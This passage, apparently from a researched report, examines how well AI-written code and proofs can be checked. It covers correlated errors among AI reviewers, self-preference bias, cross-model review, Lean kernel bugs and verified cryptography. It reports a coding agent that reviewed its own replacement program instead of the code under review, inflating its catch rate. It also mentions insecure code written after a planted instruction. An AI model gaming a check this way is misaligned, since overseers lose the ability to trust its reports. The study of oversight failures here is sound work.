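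The same is true of the company's sale. Delinea, another access-management firm, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026, according to *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026). A team member wrote on Hacker News that the companies signed the deal a month before StrongDM published its method. Delinea may have examined the factory privately, but it was buying a whole company with an established product. McCarthy has since founded Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to his speaker profile on the conference site Sched.

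PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* notes that only a few companies have written publicly about working without humans reading the code, so there is little to compare StrongDM with. Osmani's *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026) describes another attempt, in which Dex Horthy, co-founder of the software company HumanLayer, ran a software factory for about four months without anyone looking at the code. It ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to track down.

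Osmani does not say how Horthy tested the software, so the failure does not show that hidden scenarios would have missed the problem. Horthy has not given up on unattended agents. He describes one that runs nightly, fixes a single kind of untidy code and submits a change short enough for the team to read in the morning.

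## Do AI reviewers miss the same bugs as AI authors?

When one AI system checks another's code, the reviewer may share the misunderstanding that produced the bug. StrongDM ran the same kind of risk with its digital twins. Engineers met this problem decades before language models, when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

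N-version programming runs separately written versions of a program side by side and accepts the majority's answer. It works best if the versions fail independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are unrelated, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clear of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then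 ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared every result with that of a heavily tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

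Programmers at both universities made the shared mistakes, so a common teacher does not explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do when it is 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

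Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. They also suggested that compilers and tests remove occasional slips but leave common misconceptions behind. If so, the bugs left in code that has passed its tests are mostly the ones most likely to fool a reviewer too.

They did not conclude that extra versions are useless, and their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long and solved a single problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from one piece of geometry. The program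 had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Using different agents only slightly reduced the overlap in failures. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of versions that each had at least one failure. Both versions failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs made by the same agent (65 per cent) and 87 of 158 pairs made by different agents (55 per cent).

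Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 of the million inputs for a single version to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad version accounts for more than half of all the single-version failures, and a vote easily overrides a single faulty version. Sixty-eight per cent of groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single versions. A vote cannot help when two of the three programs contain the same mistake.

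### What a shared blind spot does to the sums

The same arithmetic applies to reviewing programs as to writing them, though the tasks differ. If three AI reviewers each miss 30 per cent of bugs, and their misses are independent, 2.7 per cent of bugs (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) will get past all three.

Now suppose that all three reviewers always miss the same 20 per cent of bugs, perhaps because they make the same mistake about how a library works. Each reviewer still misses 30 per cent of bugs, made up of that 20 per cent and one in eight of the rest. All three together miss 20 per cent plus 80 per cent × (1/8)³, or 20.2 per cent.

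| Number of reviewers | Bugs all of them miss, if misses are unrelated | Bugs all of them miss, if 20 per cent are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 2 | 9 per cent | 21.3 per cent |
| 3 | 2.7 per cent | 20.2 per cent |
| 10 | 0.0006 per cent | 20.0 per cent |

A company that measures each reviewer separately will find a catch rate of 70 per cent in both cases, so it cannot tell which column describes its reviewers. To find out, it has to record which bugs each reviewer misses, as Anthropic did for its human testers and its classifier.

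An AI reviewer that reads the same code repeatedly tends to miss the same bugs. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, collected 110 short programs by a Claude model that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and had an OpenAI model read each of them eight times in separate sessions. A single reading caught 10.7 per cent. Eight independent readings at that rate would together catch about 60 per cent, but these eight caught 30 per cent. Twenty readings by three families of reviewer still caught only 48 per cent.

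Many of the bugs missed in all 20 readings may not have been visible in the material. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57 cases the specification did not settle what the program should do. This is weak evidence, because they judged the cases after the results were known and one of them was the agent that had run the experiments. But it fits the earlier example of the access check, where nobody had described the case that went wrong.

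### Different models, same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, the two models' wrong answers matched about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

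Having the same developer raised this agreement by only 2.2 percentage points in the first set and 6.6 in the second, after allowing for the other factors Kim and colleagues measured. The mistakes of more accurate models also coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies. An AI reviewer from another developer may therefore be less independent than a buyer would expect.

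These were exam questions, not code. The statistic also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not give the share of one model's mistakes that another would catch. Kim and colleagues measured something closer to this when they used one model's answers to mark another's. This method overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than the marker, because it counted wrong answers as correct when they matched the marker's own.

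Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure of similarity that accurate models would not inflate just by being right most of the time. Their starting point was an older measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models whose errors are unrelated, and which are each right 90 per cent of the time, will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91 per cent instead, which is halfway from 82 to 100, their similarity score is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each option.

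They then had nine AI judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. The models in both studies are now old, so if that trend has continued, today's AI reviewers share more mistakes with AI authors than these figures suggest.

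### What a fresh conversation fixes

A model might also review code too leniently because it wrote it. Early research on this self-preference was hard to interpret, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives the example of a model that always outperforms a much weaker rival and so is right to always prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the preference was justified. Models still favoured their own wrong answers, but mainly on tasks they were bad at.

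Whether a model reviews code in a new conversation seems to matter more than whether it wrote the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote fixes for real software problems and then rated whether the fixes were correct. In a new conversation, they rated a correct fix above a faulty one in 99 per cent of pairs. When they rated a fix in the same response in which they wrote it, the figure fell to 89 per cent, mostly because they rated faulty fixes more generously. In one test, models wrote insecure code after following a planted instruction, and were five times as likely to approve it if they judged it in the same conversation. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code had little effect.

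This makes sense if models cannot recognise their own code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models single programs and asked whether they had written them. After correction for models that tend to claim every program or none, they were right 49 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they had to pick their own program from a pair, most chose the longer one. One model, Claude Haiku, clearly favoured its own programs when judging quality, but this preference disappeared once the researchers removed comments and other marks of style.

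Starting a fresh conversation for the review is therefore an easy and sensible minimum. It removes a reason to defend the code, but gives the reviewer no knowledge that the author lacked. The benefit may also be small when the mistakes are not the model's own. In an experiment described below, where a researcher had planted the errors, a new session scored only slightly better than the original, and the difference could have been chance.

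### Changing the instructions, the model or the developer

Anthropic gives each of its reviewers a narrow job, hoping they will notice different things. Instructions do change what a reviewer reports. When Dong added one sentence to the auditor's rules telling it to look for what the visible tests do not cover, the share of faulty programs it caught rose by 31 percentage points, but the share of correct programs it rejected also rose, by 21 points. Much of the gain may have come from the auditor objecting more readily. Anthropic's design depends on reviewers with different instructions missing different bugs, which Dong did not test.

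When a different model reviews the code, the results depend heavily on which model it is. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer read it without running it, then submitted a final version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
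|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 per cent | 91.4 per cent | 82.8 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 per cent | 89.7 per cent | 84.5 per cent |

Claude's review helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, but so did GPT-5.5's review of its own work. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three that had failed and broke 13 that had worked. No pairing did better than Claude writing alone. On these problems, the reviewer's skill mattered more than whether it was a different model from the author.

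Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gives a better case for mixing models. Song planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. The two models found partly different errors, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheap model from a third developer did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The records of Claude's reviews are less reliable than the others, because Song has no raw output for them and had to discard one run.

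Comparisons like these need repeat runs of the same model as a baseline, because a model finds different things each time it reads the same code. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that two models each found problems the other had missed, but warns against attributing this to differences between the models, since nobody had run either one twice. In Song's data, two runs of one model shared 52 per cent of their combined findings and runs of different models shared 37 to 46 per cent, so using a second model added some variety, but not a great deal.

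Two reviewers can have very different catch rates because of how they judge the problems they find, not how many they find. When Dong replaced the OpenAI auditor with a stronger model from the company that made the code-writing model, the catch rate fell from 30 per cent to under 4. Yet the new auditor had found problems in 59 per cent of the faulty programs, against 35 per cent for the old one, and had marked most of them as advice. The two models also ran with different settings, so the drop is not strong evidence for using a reviewer from another company.

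### Running the code

A check can also be independent because it uses a different method, such as running the code instead of reading it. The author and the reviewer may both believe that a function handles an empty list, and running it on one will show whether it does.

Dong also compared an AI auditor with ordinary checking programs. One program traced every number in a scientific report back to the results file and run log. It caught all 49 reports that contradicted those sources, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong figure appeared in the report and both sources. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. In another experiment, a program that compared data with its documentation caught 92 of 140 planted faults, the AI auditor caught 65, and together they caught 112. They would have caught about 114 if their misses had been unrelated. This program and the AI auditor came much closer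 to independence than repeated readings by one model did, although they were checking data, not code.

AI reviewers can miss many bugs even when they can run code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 fixes to Django, a widely used web framework. AI agents had written the fixes, and all 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. Opus, the most capable of the three, still accepted 67 per cent of the wrong fixes at its low effort setting, in which it does less work before answering. At high effort it accepted 45 per cent, the lowest share for any model at any setting.

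Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company whose product uses AI reviewers in this way, may have made the task harder than it should be. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original problem report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so the reviewer would again have to find a requirement that nobody stated.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested a coding agent that was allowed to run code. The agent accepted none of 157 faulty programs, but it also rejected 18.2 per cent of the correct ones. According to the logs, in 168 of the 171 sessions in which it used commands, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. Its perfect catch rate is therefore not evidence for the value of running code, because it almost never ran the code it was supposed to check. A company that wants this kind of independence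 should have an ordinary program run the tests on the submitted change and record the result.

An AI reviewer also reads text that an attacker may have written, so it should have few permissions and should never be the only check.

### False alarms against misses

Most AI review of AI-written code on GitHub is not very independent. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 pull requests that AI products had both written and reviewed. In 84 per cent of them, the same product was the author and a reviewer. Similarly, 47 per cent of LeadDev's respondents said that their agents review their own code. Three of the four products that both wrote and reviewed code left more comments on their own pull requests than on those of other products, so they were not obviously lenient towards their own work. But the number of comments does not measure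 how many bugs the reviewers caught, and two products may run on the same model.

Developers don't adopt most of the code changes that AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6 per cent of the AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5 per cent of the human reviewers'. The adopted AI suggestions added more length and complexity to the code than the adopted human ones. About 86 per cent of the conversations started by an AI reviewer ended with its first comment.

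Adoption is a rough measure of accuracy, because developers can ignore correct suggestions and people may comment only when they care about the answer. It still matters, because review comments that nobody reads don't catch bugs. According to OpenAI, engineers at the software company Datadog ignored earlier AI review tools because their suggestions were shallow or noisy.

OpenAI trained its own reviewer with this in mind. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, start from the position that nobody can assume AI systems write trustworthy code. According to a summary, ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), they put precision (the share of the reviewer's comments that are right) ahead of recall (the share of bugs it catches). Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7 per cent of its comments. In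 a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz (2025) adds that the reviewer does much better when it can see the whole repository and not just the edited lines. OpenAI gave the reviewer more information, but it is the same model as the author.

False alarms matter so much because most changes are sound. If a share *f* of changes is faulty, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of those and wrongly rejects a share *a* of the rest, then the share of its rejections that are right is:

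*fc* / (*fc* + (1 − *f*)*a*)

The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that 5 per cent of changes are faulty. The tests differed in difficulty, so the table does not show which reviewer is best.

| Reviewer | Faulty code caught | Correct code rejected | Rejections that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong: one model, eight readings | 30 per cent | 16 per cent | 9 per cent |
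| Dong: three families, 20 readings | 48 per cent | 36 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Shen and colleagues: average of all models and settings | 41 per cent | 9 per cent | 20 per cent |
| *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*: coding agent | 100 per cent | 18 per cent | 22 per cent |

Even the agent that caught every faulty program would be wrong in nearly four of every five rejections. Adding reviewers makes this worse if any one of them can block a change, because their false alarms add up while they increasingly catch the same bugs. Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct, however. When Dong read the auditor's objections to supposedly clean data and reports, some pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

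OpenAI's preference for few false alarms suits a reviewer that advises people, because a person can still find what it misses. It suits a reviewer that approves changes by itself much less well, because a missed bug goes straight into the codebase, while a false alarm only takes someone's time to check the change. A company that starts letting its AI reviewer approve changes without a person should therefore lower the reviewer's threshold for flagging problems and measure its catch rate again. It could measure this as Datadog did, by reconstructing the pull requests behind past incidents and running the reviewer on them.

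## Machine-checked proofs: trusting what is too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros control how the primes are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines long, and one person reading 300 lines an hour would need about 28 working years to finish it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

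Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs, and Mathlib is its shared library of mathematics. The people who certified the proof had not read it, but relied on programs that check every step and on experts who had read the few lines stating what it proves. The same method works for software, as long as somebody has stated exactly what the software must do.

### Finding a proof and checking one

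Checking a proof is much easier than finding it. For example, if a number *n* is even, so is *n* + 2. "Even" means that *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. A Lean proof of this claim supplies the number *k* + 1 and a calculation showing that *n* + 2 = 2(*k* + 1). Because the proof supplies *k* + 1, Lean's checking program, called the kernel, only has to confirm that the calculation follows Lean's rules. A long proof consists of many such steps, each using only results that the kernel has already accepted.

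The kernel checks the steps by fixed rules, so it makes no difference whether a mathematician, an AI system or a fraudster wrote them. An AI reviewer has to judge whether the reasoning is sound, and may share the author's mistake.

Machine checking is also fast. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded the checks he ran on the day of the release. The raw proof fills 62 gigabytes. A checker called con-leche accepted its 1.47 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and another, nanoda, took about 28 minutes.

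Lean source code can run its own programs during compilation, so a malicious proof could in principle tamper with the check. To prevent this, the Lean and Mathlib communities exported the proof to a plain data file and ran the checkers on that.

### The false disproof of July 2026

A kernel is a program too, and it can have bugs. In July Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

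de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how this happened. Leonardo de Moura is Lean's chief architect. The kernel had skipped a check in one place. Nanoda made that check but had an unrelated gap of its own, and the false proof went through both. Nanoda's gap had been public for a week. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design. The release note from Lean (2026) warned that the bug could make the kernel accept any theorem at all, and urged people who might face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

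Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof system Isabelle, doubts that extra checkers are worth the trouble. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) says he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel let through. Two days later, de Moura partly answered him by reporting that an OpenAI model specialised in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. But people were looking for those bugs, and de Moura does not report any published theorem that depended on them.

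Lean's developers have since proved that a checker is sound. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote con-leche, together with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent with ordinary set theory. The proof assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, supervised the work closely. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause a wrong answer, so Breitner also made con-ron, a version in a different programming language. A compiler bug could make both checkers wrong only if it existed in both languages' compilers.

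Claude helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, wrote one of the checkers and ran Sutherland's checks for him. That would be a good reason to distrust the result in ordinary code review, but it matters much less here because Lean's official kernel and nanoda, which the programmer Chris Bailey wrote, also accepted the proof, and dozens of people compiled it themselves. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

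### The part that people read

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that it is the statement people care about. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines. In ordinary notation, it reads:

for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2

A reader has to confirm that this is the famous conjecture and that Mathlib's ζ is the function mathematicians mean. Experts in number theory had confirmed both well before Alpöge's release. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months earlier, so nobody had shaped it to suit this proof. Two programs then confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was exactly that statement.

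Reviewers also need to check the axioms, since an author could assume what he was supposed to prove. Sutherland's audit showed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It would also have revealed a missing step, because Lean lists each skipped proof as a use of an extra axiom.

Reading the statement is not always so easy. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is 3 or more. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In another case, the AI company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a statement that rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Reading them at 300 lines an hour would take about 19 hours, and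 probably longer for mathematics this dense. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the key definitions carefully. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

Checking a proof also doesn't verify the text that comes with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not follow the argument in the written version. The Lean proof can be correct even if the written one has a gap. Code comments pose a similar problem when they describe what the code was meant to do rather than what it does.

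The other purposes of review are harder to serve this way. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the proof with his own checks, but he is still working on an explanation that mathematicians can follow. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the argument to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. A version of about 76,000 lines, which Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted with Claude on 25 November, may help people understand the proof sooner. One person could read it in about six weeks.

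### What a sorting function has to do

For software, the counterpart of the theorem is a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. The proof shows that the code meets the specification for every possible input, and the checker verifies the proof.

Suppose an agent writes a function that sorts a list of numbers by starting with an empty list and inserting the numbers one at a time, each just before the first larger one. The proof that the output is always in order needs two facts. An empty list is in order, and inserting a number this way keeps an ordered list in order, because the numbers before it are no larger and the numbers after it are larger. Together these facts prove that the function works for lists of every length, which no set of tests could do.

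But "the output is in order" is a poor specification. A function that always returns an empty list also meets it, since an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The table shows what happens as the specification gets stricter, with the list 3, 1, 2, 1 as input.

| The output must | A useless function that qualifies | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| Be in order | Return an empty list | (nothing) |
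| Also have the same length as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Also contain only numbers from the input | Repeat the smallest number | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Also contain each number as often as the input does | None | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

The last version allows only the right answer, but it doesn't limit the running time. A function that tries every possible ordering until it finds a sorted one would pass. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years.

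In mathematics, a misstatement often makes the theorem false, as with Fermat's Last Theorem above, and then nobody can prove it. Xena points out that the best evidence that Axiom's 5,600 lines of definitions are right is that its system proved the theorem. Software has less of this protection, because a forgotten requirement makes a specification easier to meet and the proof goes through without warning. An agent that writes the code, the specification and the proof could make all three agree on the wrong thing, so a person has to read or write the specification.

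Trying to prove a rule can still expose a conflict that hidden test scenarios would miss. One example is the access check that let Ana into the payments database after her dismissal. The rule "nobody whom Okta has removed from the group gets in" applies even when the connection to Okta fails, so an attempt to prove it would fail at the line that falls back on a saved answer. The same would happen with any program that keeps people working while Okta is unreachable, because the program cannot know who has been dismissed in the meantime. Somebody would have to choose between the rule and uninterrupted access, or find a compromise. For example, they could let saved answers expire after five minutes, and prove that nobody gets in more than five minutes after their removal.

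### Amazon's verified cryptography

Cryptography suits this method because published standards already define the right answers, so nobody has to write the specification from scratch. AWS-LC, Amazon's open-source cryptographic library, performs trillions of operations a day. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* (Kostic and Chapman, 2026) describes what Amazon has proved about its code for two new standards meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA makes and verifies digital signatures.

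For the parts of the code written in the programming language C, 384 proofs establish that the code never reads or writes memory it shouldn't and never treats one type of data as another. They do not establish that it computes the right answer. The fastest parts are written in assembly, which spells out the processor's instructions. Another 63 proofs establish that this assembly code gives the right results, uses memory safely and runs in constant time, meaning that its running time does not depend on secret values.

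These 63 proofs depend on a model of the processor but not on a compiler, because programmers write assembly directly. The model comes from s2n-bignum, Amazon's library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and describes what each instruction does on the two main families of processor. If a real chip behaves differently, the proof doesn't apply to that chip. Kostic and Chapman say people must still ask whether the model matches real processors, whether the specifications match what users need, and whether the proof tools are sound.

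Timing requires its own proof because code can give all the right answers and still leak secrets through how long it takes to run. The security company AISLE found an example in AWS-LC's C code for an older encryption method called AES-CCM. Each message carries an authentication tag, which shows that nobody has altered it. The code compared this tag with the correct one and stopped at the first byte that differed. An attacker who can measure the comparison time precisely can work out the correct tag one byte at a time. For a 16-byte tag, this takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while trying whole tags could take 256¹⁶. The fix compares every byte each time. A proof that the code accepts only correct tags would have held before and after the fix.

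In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) warns that compilers can turn code written to run in constant time into code whose running time depends on secrets. He is chief research scientist at Cryspen, which makes the verified library libcrux, and he writes that the company does not guarantee the timing of the compiled program.

### Thirteen faults in two verified libraries

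The most detailed public record of faults in formally verified cryptography also concerns libcrux. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen faults in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code that no proof covered, and four were in the specifications and proofs. The table lists the main ones.

| Fault | Inside or outside the proof? | Did the running code misbehave? |
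|---|---|---|
| A counter that returns to zero, so that encryption reuses a number meant for one use | Outside | Yes |
| Bytes in the wrong order, which made decryption fail in the messaging app Signal's protocol | Outside | Yes |
| Two departures from the standard in the code that verifies ML-DSA signatures | Outside | Yes |
| A wrong rounding constant for ML-KEM | Inside, in the specification | No |
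| A missing conversion step for ML-KEM | Inside, in the specification | No |
| A false claim about the size of certain numbers | Inside, in a proof | No |
| A wrong description of a multiplication instruction | Inside, in an assumption | None reported |

ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 into *d* bits. To decompress a number *x*, a program multiplies it by 3,329, adds half of 2*ᵈ* for rounding, and divides by 2*ᵈ*. The specification mistakenly added 1,664, which is the rounding constant for compression. With *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, it gave 1,664 / 2 = 832 instead of 0. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), the code that runs had the right formula.

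No valid proof can connect a specification to a program that disagrees with it, so anyone who tried to complete the proof would have noticed the mismatch. But Cryspen had set the tool to accept that part without a proof. The tool also accepted without proof the false claim about sizes, that numbers up to 4,095 fit into a single bit. It skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated check that switched them on, although a status page listed the module as fully verified.

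Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, sells security work and is in an open quarrel with Cryspen, which is a reason to discount its tone somewhat. But its examples give file names and line numbers, and Cryspen fixed both signature faults in March (Symbolic Software, 2026). In a post published the same day as Symbolic Software's, Bhargavan maintained that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. That is defensible if "code" means what runs on a customer's machine. He wrote that in ten years of work on such libraries, bugs had repeatedly turned up in the unverified parts while large verified parts stayed free of them. He also mentioned two earlier errors in the specifications of HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux.

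The table fits his account, since every fault known to have affected users was outside the proofs. But where the tool had skipped the proof, the code was correct only because a programmer had written it correctly. Two of the faults outside the proofs also affected signature verification, which is critical code. A company that buys a "verified" library needs to know which functions the proofs cover, and should run the checker itself on the version it ships, with nothing skipped. Kobeissi found the same types of gap in Amazon's verified library, but he also found that the two projects differed greatly in how they documented their limits and ran their proofs.

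What the tools verify can also differ from the code itself. Cryspen's tool translates Rust programs into a language for proofs, and the proofs are about the translation. Kobeissi (2026) reports in *Verification Facade* that the translation can change security-relevant behaviour.

### Proofs written by agents

Until recently, the main reason not to prove software correct was the amount of work it took. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. This year Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem.

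Amazon's engineers saw a similar change on a smaller scale. Kostic and Chapman report that people wrote all the assembly proofs for ML-KEM. For ML-DSA, one engineer gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ML-KEM code with its proof and asked it to write a proof for the corresponding ML-DSA code. Claude drafted the proof, and the engineer corrected it with Claude's help. This took two weeks for a central part of the algorithm. Another part took a week, with Claude able to run the proof checker itself; the ML-KEM version of that part had needed 2,800 lines of proof for 150 lines of code. In both cases Claude had a closely related proof to imitate. The engineers next want agents to write proofs without one.

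Agents have also written whole programs with proofs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The program passed the test suite, and the AI proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original:

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*, for every *x* smaller than one gibibyte

This guarantee is useful, but like the first sorting specification, it is easy to meet with a useless program. A "compressor" that returns every file unchanged would satisfy it without saving any space. The theorem also covers only files that the matching compressor produced, not damaged or malicious files from the internet.

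Verified code need not be slow, either. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib with about 31 per cent fewer processor instructions than Lean's official kernel. The people involved chose to present these successes, so they don't show how often agents fail. A failed proof does little harm because the checker rejects it, and the company loses only time and the money spent on computing, though these losses can be substantial. The Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to compile the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores from Anthropic.

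### Evidence files for what nobody can prove

Many requirements can't be stated exactly. Niko Matsakis, a designer of Rust who works at Amazon, gives the example of a rule that a warning must appear prominently on every relevant form, where no formula defines "prominently". Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, adds that even a simple idea can be tedious to state precisely, so programmers will probably ask an agent to write the formal version. People also won't bother with a proof when a mistake would be less trouble than the proof.

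For such requirements, he proposes that the agent use judgement but record the evidence for it. For the warning, it would write a file that lists the forms, code and tests it looked at and explains why it considers the warning prominent. Before each merge, an ordinary program checks that the file exists and that the listed inputs are still accurate. If somebody edits one of the forms, the check fails and an agent has to reassess the requirement. The program cannot judge the explanation, which is ordinary prose.

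Matsakis expects the files to become more valuable over time, because other agents can recheck the reasoning, even if nothing has changed, and find things the first agent overlooked. He calls this a correctness ratchet. It will probably work best with newer models or different instructions, because another session of the same model tends to miss the same faults. A later agent might also be persuaded by a fluent but mistaken explanation, so it would be sensible to have it reach its own verdict before reading the old one.

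The check detects changes only in the inputs on its list. If an engineer adds another form and nobody connects it with the requirement, the check still passes because none of the listed inputs has changed. Matsakis's experimental tool, Habeas Codicem, reduces this risk by letting programmers label the functions and tests that belong to a requirement. The agent must then include those functions and tests in its evidence.

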